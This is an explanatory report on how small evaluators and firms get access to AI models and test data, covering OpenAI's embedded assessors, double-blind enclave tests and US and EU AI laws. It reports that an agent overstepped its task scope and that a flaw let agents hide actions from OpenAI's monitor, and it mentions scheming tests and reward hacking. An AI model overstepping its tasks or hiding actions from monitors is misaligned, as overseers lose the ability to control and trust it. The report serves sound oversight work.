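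*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits if they followed rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts, and independent bodies such as universities would help decide who qualified. Outside review matters because a developer might otherwise refuse to protect its critics, and because criminals could claim to be researchers.

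Progress since then has been limited. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting this kind of research from the legal ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over their platforms. In 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still recommended that policymakers and developers introduce safe harbours, limited to auditors who follow best practice and designed so that someone remains liable for harm. Hurel and colleagues suggest writing similar protection into evaluators' contracts, but this would not help someone who tests a public model without a contract.

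OpenAI instead approves some testers in advance. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, checks the identity of security researchers and gives approved ones access to more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues point out that it covers only cybersecurity. A biologist or doctor who wants to test for other risks would need another route.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

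From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, test the system it uses to monitor its own agents. They could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

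No customer could have run this test, because OpenAI does not sell access to its internal monitor. The researchers who ran the test had to use company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed.

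In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four embedded assessors. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that builds tools for examining AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models). The terms vary widely, but OpenAI said the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and documentation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

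| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models work against their developers in secret, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with code, data, training records and intermediate versions of models | Only agreed claims, models and periods, and only approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts and monitoring records | One run, with a broader test of monitoring still to be agreed |
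| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour | Model internals, examined with Goodfire's own software | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

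Apollo's terms show most clearly how OpenAI and its assessors share control. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. Apollo will publish two reports. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. METR and Redwood did not have the same freedom in the summer.

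Critics say the programme is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees may be less willing to report a problem if their employer will hear about the conversation.

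Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of wanting to "quietly walk back" the promise. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew the arrangements well, but he was also in dispute with the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors can investigate. Mother Jones discloses in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

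The published terms support much of this criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety policies, as the broader AAL-2 audits would probably need to. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

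OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides could be right, because the assessors will see far more than other evaluators usually do but cannot look around freely as an employee might.

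### Organisations outside the programme

OpenAI says it will keep working with other third parties, including some that mainly test models at or near release or review public documents. In practice, the company has to choose them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting outside experts to test its models, which does little to help groups the company doesn't know.

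The four-person non-profit could not copy Apollo's arrangement anyway. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which would cost about $570,000 in pay alone at METR's lowest technical salary. The non-profit could send one person, but would lose a quarter of its staff for those months.

The assessors' reports may still help outside testers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings on how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). A small evaluator could use those findings to avoid the same weaknesses in its own tests, though it might have to take some of them on trust because the evidence may be confidential.

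Small evaluators cannot test some of the most capable systems because developers restrict their release. OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model after the agent failed to stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro. The decision protects customers, but it means only OpenAI and the testers it selects can check how serious the problem is. A model can also cause harm before anyone can buy it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

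Companies sometimes give approved users a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. If the non-profit finds that the public version refuses every request to attack a network, that result does not show how the permissive version would respond to someone using an approved customer's stolen password. The non-profit can describe only the version it tested, and should name that version in its report.

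### Renting a model

The health-advice company cannot inspect its rented model's training data to see which medical sources it includes, or examine the provider's filters. If the chatbot starts refusing to discuss chest pain, the company may not know whether the cause is a change to the model, a filter or the company's own instructions.

Some of the missing information would be fairly harmless to share. Charnock and colleagues' lowest tier of disclosure includes the topics covered in safety training, a description of how the model should behave, a list of safeguards and the types of incident that the developer tracks. They designed this for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, but it would also help a small company decide what to test. For example, if the provider's safety training covered self-harm but not medical emergencies, the company would know to concentrate its doctor's time on medical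 emergencies.

The provider can also change the model that the product uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it remains valid. The company can do this easily by saving its own instructions with the model version and date. If the provider sells fixed versions, the company can stay on one until it has tested the next, though the provider will probably withdraw the old version eventually and the company will have to switch.

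Keeping the old answers makes it easier to notice when an update has made things worse. Suppose the company sends each of its 200 messages five times and counts a message as a failure if most of the answers are wrong. Six messages fail before an update, and the same six plus another six fail afterwards. If the company compares only the totals, it might blame chance, which would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. But by comparing the results for each message, it can see that six got worse and none got better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time.

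Switching to an open-weight model would protect the company from these surprise changes, which it cannot inspect, because the provider could not alter a downloaded copy. The company would then have to run the model securely and supply any filters it needed. With ten staff and nobody who knows security, it might be unable to manage the risks of doing so.

### The security case for restricting access

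Developers have good reasons not to give everyone full access to their models. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and someone who can modify them may be able to insert a backdoor that affects every later user. Researchers have shown that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous form of access, and ordinary querying as one of the least dangerous, though not harmless.

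Trusted outsiders can be a weak point in security. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate controls, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. More recently, ITPro reported that misconfigurations by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, had led to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. An evaluator who works with several developers might do so unintentionally.

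The size of these risks is uncertain. Hurel and colleagues based their ratings, which they describe as indicative, on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. Several of their examples did not involve evaluators, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. The report still argues against blanket restrictions and recommends matching safeguards to the access each test needs.

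That principle would help the non-profit. Its password test requires an agent and perhaps a version without filters, but no weights or training data, so the developer could grant access at fairly low risk. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on shared names for levels of access, such as AL1 to AL3, and to state which level each type of test requires. A small evaluator could then make a standard request instead of negotiating from scratch. Hurel and colleagues also want both sides to share information about security incidents, so that the rules can change as evidence accumulates.

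The proposed controls include passwords that expire automatically, environments that prevent data from being exported, and records of what each tester does. The developer would provide most of the technical protection. Evaluators would share responsibility for vetting staff, storing transcripts safely and reporting breaches, and might have to pass a security assessment before they start. A large evaluator can spread this work across many projects, but the non-profit would have to do much of it for a single test.

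Remote access could reduce that burden. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run some grey-box and white-box analyses through an API, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. An evaluator who runs a test on those servers may have to let the developer see the questions. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that hide data from its operators, could prevent this, but the available tools are still awkward to use and inefficient for very large computations.

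## Who holds the test data, and can it be used without being revealed?

Evaluators have good reason to hide test questions from developers, because a model that has trained on a test may score well only because it remembers the answers. But this secrecy also makes test data harder for small organisations to get.

### Why good test data is scarce

Developers train models on large amounts of web text, which often includes public test items. Testing a model can also leak questions, because an evaluator who uses the developer's API sends the developer every question in readable form. The developer could later train on those questions, deliberately or by accident.

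*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models examined. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that leaked test items raise scores, and that the effect grows with the amount of leakage and the size of the model. Leakage can therefore make a large model look further ahead of a small one than it is.

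Safety tests can miss failures when their prompts leak into training data. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of new prompts but to only 1% of prompts it saw in training. If half the test prompts have leaked, the measured failure rate is 5.5%, little more than half the true rate.

An evaluator can look for leakage by comparing scores on old items with scores on new ones of the same difficulty. With 500 of each, a drop from 70% to 60% would be more than three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 of each, the same drop would be only 1.5 standard errors, so a small evaluator might be unable to tell leakage from chance.

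Even if the questions are secret, a developer can take a test many times and publish the best result. According to the newsletter MINT Research, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models took a test with a standard error of 3 points, the best score would be about 6 points too high on average.

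Some test items are too dangerous to publish, since a detailed question and answer about making a pathogen could help an attacker. *Hashmarks* proposes a way to test such knowledge without revealing the answers. Experts put each answer through a hash function, which turns text into a code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and publish the question with the code. The developer then hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two codes match. This only works for answers with one exact wording, and short answers are easy to guess. If the answer is one of 10,000 chemicals, an attacker could hash them all and find the match.

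Real user records often make the most realistic tests, but they are confidential. One solution is to send the model to the data. MedPerf, a platform from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, lets hospitals test medical AI on patient data that never leaves the hospital. The health-advice company could not do this with its rented model, because it has no copy to send. It has its own customers' messages, but it would need to remove identifying details and make sure it was allowed to use them for testing.

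### AILuminate and its reserve prompts

MLCommons keeps most of AILuminate, its family of safety tests, closed. Version 1.0 had more than 24,000 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons released 1,200 of them, about 5%, as a public demonstration set. The family now has 59,624 prompts and has been used to test 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

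MLCommons also keeps a reserve set of prompts that no model has processed, to replace prompts as they age. According to Trask and colleagues, the companies that supplied the prompts had to follow strict rules on non-disclosure and on where the prompts came from. MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with members of the working groups that defined the hazards. The agent-testing non-profit would therefore not get a copy just by joining a working group.

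Even full access to AILuminate would not answer the health-advice company's main question. One of the twelve hazard categories is specialised advice, which covers health, elections, finance and law. If MLCommons had divided the 24,000 prompts evenly among the categories and then among these four topics, about 500 would have been about health. Version 1.0 also tested only single questions and answers, so it could not show whether a chatbot would reassure someone who first mentioned chest pain in their third message.

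MLCommons launched version 1.0 in English, with other languages to follow. Its jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, are also in English. Translating the tests would only partly solve this, because good advice depends on where the customer lives. An Urdu speaker in Britain needs the British emergency number, and a medicine that pharmacies there sell freely may require a prescription elsewhere. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has its own private prompts for harmful content in Singapore's context, which suggests that general tests do not meet its needs.

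MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* illustrates the work involved in making a custom test set. MLCommons described the kinds of people who might write hazardous prompts, listed the hazards, wrote guidelines for deciding when an answer breaks the rules, and found suppliers to write the prompts.

The health-advice company could do the same on a smaller scale. It could combine five kinds of customer, such as a parent with a feverish baby or an older man who plays down his symptoms, with eight symptoms and five levels of urgency. Writing one message for each combination would give it the 200 it needs. For a second language, a fluent speaker should write another 200 messages, because translated ones may not sound like real customers. A doctor would need another 17 hours to decide the right advice for these.

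### Why neither side will hand over its half

An evaluator can keep a private test secret from the developer of an open-weight model by downloading the model and running the test on its own computers. With a closed model, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer or the developer sends the model's weights to the evaluator.

Developers rarely take the security risk of sending out their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret. Evaluators have instead relied on contracts and on promises that the developer will not log their questions. Even an honest developer could break such a promise by accident, for example if a misconfigured system saved the questions and someone later added them to the training data.

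### How a double-blind test works

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit think tank behind *Frontier AI Auditing*. MLCommons supplied the prompts, and OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the test.

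The test ran in a secure enclave. When an enclave starts, its processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read the data. The key disappears when the enclave stops.

Even with encryption, the software inside the enclave could copy the data and send it out, so both sides need to know exactly what software is running. Each processor has a secret built in by the manufacturer, which it uses to sign a hash of the software. Changing even one line of code would change the hash. Anyone can check the signed hash, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificates. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same program, outsiders can build it themselves and check that the hashes match.

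Trask and colleagues describe a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares the prompts and the test code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to make sure that the real ones will work together.
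5. Each side sends its code and confidential data into the enclave through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive them.

The sixth step is difficult because each side's code may contain trade secrets. If the developer hides part of its code, the evaluator cannot tell whether that part would send the test questions out of the enclave. The solution is a list of permitted operations that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two sets of numbers. Software checks that the hidden sections use only operations on the list. The evaluator can then approve the code without seeing how the developer has combined the operations.

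Requiring both sides' approval also lets the evaluator control repeat testing. A developer that wanted to test 27 versions of a model and publish the best score would need the evaluator to agree to each run.

### What the pilot tested and published

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. Google had made the model generally available in July 2025, more than a year before it announced the test. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set and covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, and its staff decrypted and graded the answers afterwards. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate double-blind test of the same model with its own prompts.

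The public learned how the test worked, but nobody published a safety score for the model. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not that the test changes scores or finds problems an ordinary one would miss.

Trask and colleagues do not report how many prompts the pilot used, what it cost or how long it took. They put the extra computing at under 5%, but this figure comes from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023, not from the pilot. They write that the main obstacle is the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code.

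In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) used PySyft to run a biology test in an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and data were in place. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. That model was GPT-2, and the test data was a five-row sample from a public dataset, so neither side had anything to lose if the protection failed. The 2026 pilot is stronger evidence because both the weights and the prompts were secret.

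### What the evaluator still has to trust

People usually trust an enclave because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break it. That is less reassuring here because the cloud company also owned the model AVERI was testing.

AVERI had to trust Google in several ways. Google's own services signed and verified the final attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system was open, but outsiders could not build an identical copy because the build process uses private signing keys. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor check it against the list of permitted operations. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. Replacing the proprietary code with open-source components would have taken too much engineering work.

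Google's claim that it could not see the prompts therefore rests partly on trust in Google. The enclave still made an accidental leak much less likely, because the prompts did not pass through Google's ordinary systems in readable form. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat, though cheating would be harder than breaking a promise not to keep logs.

Evaluators must also trust the chip manufacturers. Nobody outside these companies can rebuild the lowest layers of a processor's software, and if the secret inside a processor leaked, someone could forge its attestations.

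A developer could still load a safer model into the enclave than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that also runs tests in a protected environment and lets users verify that they are interacting with a compliant model. Without such a system, an evaluator could send the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. Large differences would be suspicious, but similar answers would not prove that the models were identical.

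### Could a small evaluator use this method today?

The agent-testing non-profit could not run a double-blind test by itself, because the developer has to load the weights. It could get help with the software from OpenMined. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* invites institutions that build or evaluate proprietary models to contact OpenMined.

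Computing should not be the main expense either. The pilot used a machine with one NVIDIA H100 processor. At an assumed price of $10 an hour, a day would cost $240, and 5% more computing would add $12. Having one employee spend four weeks agreeing terms and reviewing code would cost about $22,000 at METR's lowest technical salary.

The largest models would not fit on the pilot's machine. Its processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes. Holding that model would take at least 13 of these processors, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues describe such a cluster as the next milestone.

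Approving all the code in advance suits a fixed list of questions better than red teaming or agent testing. Both sides would have to approve software that let a red-teamer reword a request after a refusal. The enclave restricts outside connections, so the non-profit's agents would need a complete simulated workplace inside it.

Other small groups are working on the idea. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system for grey-box tests in enclaves. It is working with Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides a platform for running such tests and so has a commercial interest in their success. As in the pilot, the auditor would receive only the results of a computation that both sides had approved.

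For double-blind testing to become routine, developers would need to stop treating each test as a new project. A developer could approve one standard set-up for its models, and any accepted evaluator could then bring its own prompts under a standard contract. An independent body could verify the attestations so that evaluators did not have to rely on the model's owner. Trask and colleagues compare their goal to the padlock icon in a web browser, which lets people use encryption without understanding it. AVERI does not plan to provide such a service on a large scale. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the organisation's pilots aim to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

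For now, the non-profit could use the ordinary API for 80 of its 100 tasks and keep the other 20 away from every model unless it came to suspect a leak. Those 20 tasks would take up to 600 hours to write, and would stop being secret the first time the non-profit used them on a closed model. It could also detect only severe leakage with them, because with so few tasks an agent's score would have to fall by roughly 25 points before the non-profit could confidently rule out chance.

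## What does the law ask of small developers?

New American AI safety laws apply to companies that train very large models. The ten-person health-advice company rents its model, so these laws don't apply to it. The European Union also regulates some AI products based on their use, and its rules could require the company to test its chatbot thoroughly.

### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a stricter law, SB 315, in 2026. All three deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, in effect every major frontier developer in the world.

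The Illinois law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliated companies had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. From January 2028, these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

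The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and to assess its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the model. Large developers must also publish how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but the act sets no minimum for their involvement.

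Frontier developers below the revenue line have much less to do. They must publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The engrossed bill, which predates the signed act, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large developers.

The law's requirements depend on the kind of harm as well as the size of the developer. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice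 to one customer at a time falls outside this definition, however many customers it harms.

The law may be unclear for small firms that fine-tune a downloaded frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the operations used for the original training count together with those used for later modifications. If this means a small firm inherits the original developer's total, fine-tuning could make it a frontier developer. It would then have to submit the short report and incident notices, but would not need the audit.

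The laws may help the health-advice company indirectly. The short report must list a model's supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions, so the company could check whether its provider supports Urdu or restricts medical use. The provider's published risk assessments will be less useful because they cover catastrophic risks, not advice about symptoms such as chest pain.

### California's voluntary audits

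In September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws on outside testing. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Sen. Jerry McNerney's SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. In announcing the signing, McNerney's office described the framework as voluntary.

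SB 813 does not require anyone to undergo an audit to sell AI in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), but it could still affect small developers through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

Suppose the health company's chatbot tells a customer with chest pain to rest, and the customer sues. If the company had paid for an audit, it could show the court that it took care. Without one, its lawyers would have to rely on its own test of 200 messages. A large competitor could more easily afford the better evidence, although the law treats both companies alike.

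### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed national rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois, then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending figure to enter a tier.

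| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether the developer follows its own framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus a review at least every six months of whether the framework is good enough |

The review matters because a developer with weak rules could pass the audit by following them. Government-licensed organisations would carry out the reviews using officially approved methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because the methods can then change as models do.

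The four-person non-profit would struggle to qualify for a licence, but it might still find work as a subcontractor. The bill lets a licensed organisation hire specialists for part of a review, so the non-profit could test agents while someone else reviewed the company's policies. It would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest for its share of the work.

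The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to committee on 23 July. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, but on 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive. The full text of the rewrite had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

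Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

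### The European rules

The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws by requiring developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including with adversarial testing, which is close to red teaming. A model normally falls into this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and there is no minimum revenue for the developer. These duties began in August 2025.

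The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators and for independent outside tests. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as another model it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. Small signatories can ask the EU's AI Office for support.

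The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but also weakens the pressure to fix it. If every established evaluator is busy with OpenAI or Anthropic, a little-known developer could release its model without an outside test. It would still have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

Separate rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, and AI that forms part of certain regulated products. Providers must manage risks, test the system against measures they chose in advance, keep technical documents and arrange for human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

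The health-advice company's duties depend largely on how it describes its chatbot. If it offers general health information, its main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If it claims that the chatbot can judge whether someone's symptoms need hospital treatment, the chatbot is probably a medical device that needs outside approval, and therefore a high-risk system. Having only ten staff would not exempt the company.

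### Which developers the thresholds catch

Developers can estimate the computation needed to train a model with a standard approximation:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but well below the American one, which the model would exceed only if it were trained on more than 83 trillion tokens.

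Few small companies could afford to cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million processor-hours and cost nearly $140 million. A company that struggles to pay for a $4,800 test could not afford that, although one with 30 staff and wealthy investors could.

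Four invented developers show how differently the rules sort them.

| Developer | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-advice company renting a model | No duties | No duties | Must test if the chatbot is a high-risk medical device |
| Start-up of 30 people: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $20 million a year, AI spending of $1.2 billion over three years | Short report and incident notices | Yearly audit | Must evaluate the model |
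| Ten-person subsidiary: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, group revenue of $600 million a year, AI spending of $300 million over three years | Yearly audit | Public report and incident notices | Must evaluate the model |
| Lab of 20 people: 5 × 10²⁴ operations, model as good at hacking as the leading ones | No duties | No duties | Must evaluate the model only if the European Commission designates it |

The start-up and the subsidiary trained equally large models, yet Illinois would require an audit only of the subsidiary, and the federal bill only of the start-up. This could cause trouble for Trahan's rewrite, under which state laws survive if they are "more protective", because Illinois law protects the public better in the subsidiary's case and the federal bill does in the start-up's.

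The 20-person lab illustrates the main weakness of thresholds based on computation. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so dangerous models may increasingly fall below a fixed threshold. The original FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds to exempt companies whose large models had become ordinary, but not lower them to cover small models that had become dangerous.

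Revenue is easy to check but can lag behind the risk. Under the Illinois law, a company that released its first model in January 2028 and earned $2 billion that year would not count as large until January 2029. It would then have 90 days before the audit duty began. A developer that gave away an open-weight model might never earn enough to need an audit, even if millions of people downloaded it.

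The European Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of models above it. This power comes closest to regulating what a model can do. But officials first have to learn that the model is dangerous, which may require tests that a small lab has not done. Computation is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate it before training starts.

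### What compliance costs a small firm

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act date from 2021, before lawmakers had settled the final text. A study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated how many hours each duty would take and multiplied them by a standard wage. It put the cost of compliance at about €29,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, assuming the firm did none of the required work already.

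The larger expense was a quality management system, the set of written procedures a firm uses to control how it designs, tests and changes its product. The study estimated that a firm starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to warn that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. That is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. CEPS researchers objected that many firms already had much of what they needed and that one quality system could serve several products.

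The €400,000 figure is a poor guide to the average firm's costs, but a young company with one product and no written procedures could come close to it. Neither side measured what firms had paid, because the duties had not begun. The estimates also suggest that running tests may be a small part of the cost. Sending the health company's 1,000 queries costs $12, while its doctor needs about 17 hours to decide the right advice for them.

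The Act offers small firms some relief. They can submit their technical documents on a simplified form, and the bodies that approve products must take a firm's size into account when setting fees. Fines for small firms are capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, while the cap for larger firms is the higher of the two. These measures do not reduce the hours a doctor must spend on an evaluation that needs one.

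Small firms also get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. A sandbox could help the health company find out early whether its chatbot counts as a medical device. But applying, preparing documents and meeting officials all take staff time. Spain, which set up an early AI sandbox, chose 12 systems for it in 2025. That is too few to tell whether sandboxes save ordinary small firms money, and firms that apply are likely to be better prepared than those that do not.

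### Demands from customers, insurers and public buyers

A company exempt from a testing law may still have to produce test results to win business. Under the AI Act, if the health company supplied its chatbot to a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices, the two would need a written agreement on what information and technical access the manufacturer would get. The manufacturer is responsible for the whole device, so it would probably want evidence that the chatbot works.

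Public buyers can also set their own conditions. The original FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set requirements for the AI they buy and to regulate companies that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state hospital could therefore require test results from a ten-person supplier that no frontier law covers.

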